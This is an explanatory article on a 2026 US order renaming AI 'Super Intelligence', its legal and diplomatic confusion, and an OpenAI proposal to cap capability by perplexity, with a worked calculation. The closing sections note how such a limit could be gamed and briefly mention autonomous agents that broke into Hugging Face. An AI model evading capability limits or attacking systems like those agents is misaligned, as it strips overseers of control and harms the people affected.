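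Statutory definitions have not changed. A president can tell agencies which words to use in their reports, but only Congress can amend a statute. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are unless Congress or an agency separately amends them.

The order did start a process that could change the law. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a legal definition. That put the deadline at November 28. The draft was also meant to cover possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. Wiley expects any such changes to affect laws on AI research, computer chips and technical standards. Only Congress could enact them, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California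 Democrat, doubts that it will. He said that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model that is close to, or has reached, "the high bar of super intelligence".

### Why rename AI?

White House spokesperson Liz Huston explained the change in October by saying that the government should use a name that reflects the technology's "full promise and opportunities", according to Silverman's *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"* (2026).

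Critics largely agree that the aim is promotion but view it less favourably. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, interprets the renaming as an attempt to escape a public backlash over data centres, jobs and catastrophic risks. Huang had started calling data centres "super intelligence factories". Hendrix connects the name to Trump's desire to look dominant and quotes his remark that "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins."

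Lawler's explanation fits the timing well, but the new name is an odd choice for calming people. Bostrom wrote a book about the dangers of superintelligence, and tens of millions of people who had never heard the word are now learning it from the government. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% chose "super intelligence". The poll measured which name people preferred, so it doesn't show whether the new one makes them more or less afraid.

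Elon Musk said he would rename his company's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. Representatives of other AI companies told Lawler privately that they would say "SI" when dealing with the president and the federal government, but some doubted that the term would spread further.

### How agencies applied it

Giella found in early December that agencies had mostly complied, but that both terms still appeared on their websites. The State Department describes Pax Silica, its programme on the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down the page. When the Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

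The order allows some of this inconsistency because it sets no deadline for agencies to finish switching and doesn't require them to change old documents. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that a department cable extended the new term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged. An official writing about a law therefore has to use the old term for the law's language and the new term elsewhere.

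Other pages dropped "AI" completely. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a log kept by the small tracking site Inside the Suits, counted 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on AI.gov on October 2. By October 29, AI.gov had been renamed SI.gov and no longer contained "AI". The log also notes that the White House's fact sheet for the order referred to the previous administration's "SI policies", although nobody used that term at the time.

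Companies have to keep track of two vocabularies. Dickey (2026) points out in *AI by any other name?* that federal guidance may say "SI" while statutes, state laws, contracts and company policies still say "AI", and that the two terms may not mean the same thing in every context. For example, a hospital that had agreed to report "AI incidents" to its insurer would have to check whether a federal notice about "SI incidents" concerned the same events. The day after Trump signed his order, California Governor Gavin Newsom directed state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

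### One word for spam filters and for banned systems

The same word now refers to all AI in federal documents and to a small, dangerous part of it in pending bills.

| System | The order's "Super Intelligence" | Sanders and Casar's ban, as reported | The 2025 Superintelligence Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | No | No |
| Today's leading models | Yes | Disputed | No |
| A system far better than experts at almost everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

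If Congress passed the ban, the similar terms would cause little trouble in court, because judges would apply the act's definition regardless of the order's wording. Confusion is more likely earlier, during the debate over whether to pass it. An opponent could truthfully say that the government uses "Super Intelligence" to screen email and that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, leaving listeners to conclude wrongly that the ban would cover email screening. A supporter could likewise quote the White House as evidence that superintelligence has already arrived.

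In the first week of December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and asked Congress to ban superintelligence. That Friday, Trump said he liked the word "super", then added, "Sometimes it might be too super." A voter who heard both might think they disagreed about the same systems.

Ordinary speech has the same problem. On November 13 a telecommunications failure grounded flights across the United States, and a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whether AI might be involved. Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here," and said he couldn't rule anything out. He meant that software might have failed. If "SI" is read in Bostrom's sense, his answer means the government couldn't rule out that a machine far more intelligent than people had grounded the flights.

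The renaming also reverses the usual order of the terms. Researchers treat AGI as a step on the way to superintelligence. The government's term "Super Intelligence" includes everything from spam filters upward, and AGI would be a small and advanced part of it. The Pentagon committee that must write a policy on AGI would therefore be studying systems much more capable than most of those the government calls "Super Intelligence".

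People warning about superintelligence in the older sense now have to explain which sense they mean. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had used Trump's term on an earnings call in October.

### "Super intelligence" in the talks with China

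After Trump's UN speech, a State Department official told American diplomats to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents and negotiating positions. The term therefore reached talks with China almost at once. Axios covered the first result in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After a September summit, the United States announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. Here "super intelligence" meant AI of any kind, not specifically machines smarter than people.

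Trump used the term the same way in a television interview broadcast on November 8, when he said that President Xi Jinping was "all in to SI, as I call it". The phrase "as I call it" shows that the label was Trump's, not Xi's.

The two leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported this as an agreement on "military SI", though it appeared in no written statement after the talks.

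The choice of word could cause a dispute if the two countries ever write an agreement. Chinese uses 人工智能 for AI and 超级智能 for superintelligence. If a translator rendered "Super Intelligence" literally, a Chinese official might read a promise to control it as applying to machines that don't yet exist. An American official who followed the order's definition would think the promise covered every AI system in use. Each government could then sincerely accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

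China's phrase "under human control" is more useful than either noun because it describes what the two countries want to prevent. It still leaves much undecided, including what counts as control. For example, a drone operator who approves 200 targets an hour is involved in every decision but may control very few of them.

### A limit measured by perplexity

At the end of November, Altman and Brockman made a proposal that depended less on what AI was called. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI companies would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They were using the word in its older sense, whereas its meaning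 in Trump's order covered products OpenAI had been selling for years.

Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model part of a passage and records the probability it assigned to the word that actually comes next, then repeats this for every word:

Perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

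Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N correct words. Suppose the passage is "The kettle began to boil" and the tester scores two models on its last three words.

| Correct word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| began | 12.5% | 25% |
| to | 50% | 80% |
| boil | 25% | 62.5% |
| Product of the three | 1/64 | 1/8 |
| **Perplexity** | **4** | **2** |

The cube root of 64 is 4, so Model A's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Model B's were as uncertain as a choice between two, so it predicts better. A perfect predictor would score 1. Real models usually predict fragments of words, but the arithmetic is the same. If companies had agreed on a limit of 3, Model B's developer would have to demonstrate its safeguards before going any further.

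Perplexity is an attractive measure because predicting text well requires a good deal of knowledge and reasoning. To predict the last line of a proof or a detective story, for example, a model has to work out the answer. A perplexity threshold would also cover models trained with unusual efficiency, which a compute threshold would miss. But while a developer knows its computation budget in advance, it can learn a model's perplexity only by training it.

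Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

A company could game a limit based on perplexity. Perplexity depends on the passage, and a nursery rhyme is easier for any model to predict than a chemistry paper, so the companies would have to agree on a text. A developer near the limit could then train its model to be slightly worse at predicting that kind of text without changing its other abilities. Perplexity also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people. A model's perplexity could fall from 4 to 2 because the model has learned to design a vaccine, or only because it has become better at guessing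 that "to" follows "began".

Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is the most worrying for anyone concerned about loss of control. A company that had reached the limit could still make its model much better at long tasks by rewarding it for finishing them, and this might hardly change the model's ability to predict text. The limit is meant to keep people in control, but it could encourage companies to build more of the agents that Bengio and colleagues fear.

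Perplexity measures a model's capability, not its autonomy. A model has the same perplexity whether it is answering one question or running a company's accounts for a month. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have scored the same before the attack as during it. Altman and Brockman's plan could still deal with autonomy through the safeguards that companies must demonstrate at each limit, which would then matter more than perplexity. For example, it could require proof that people can stop a model in the middle of a task.
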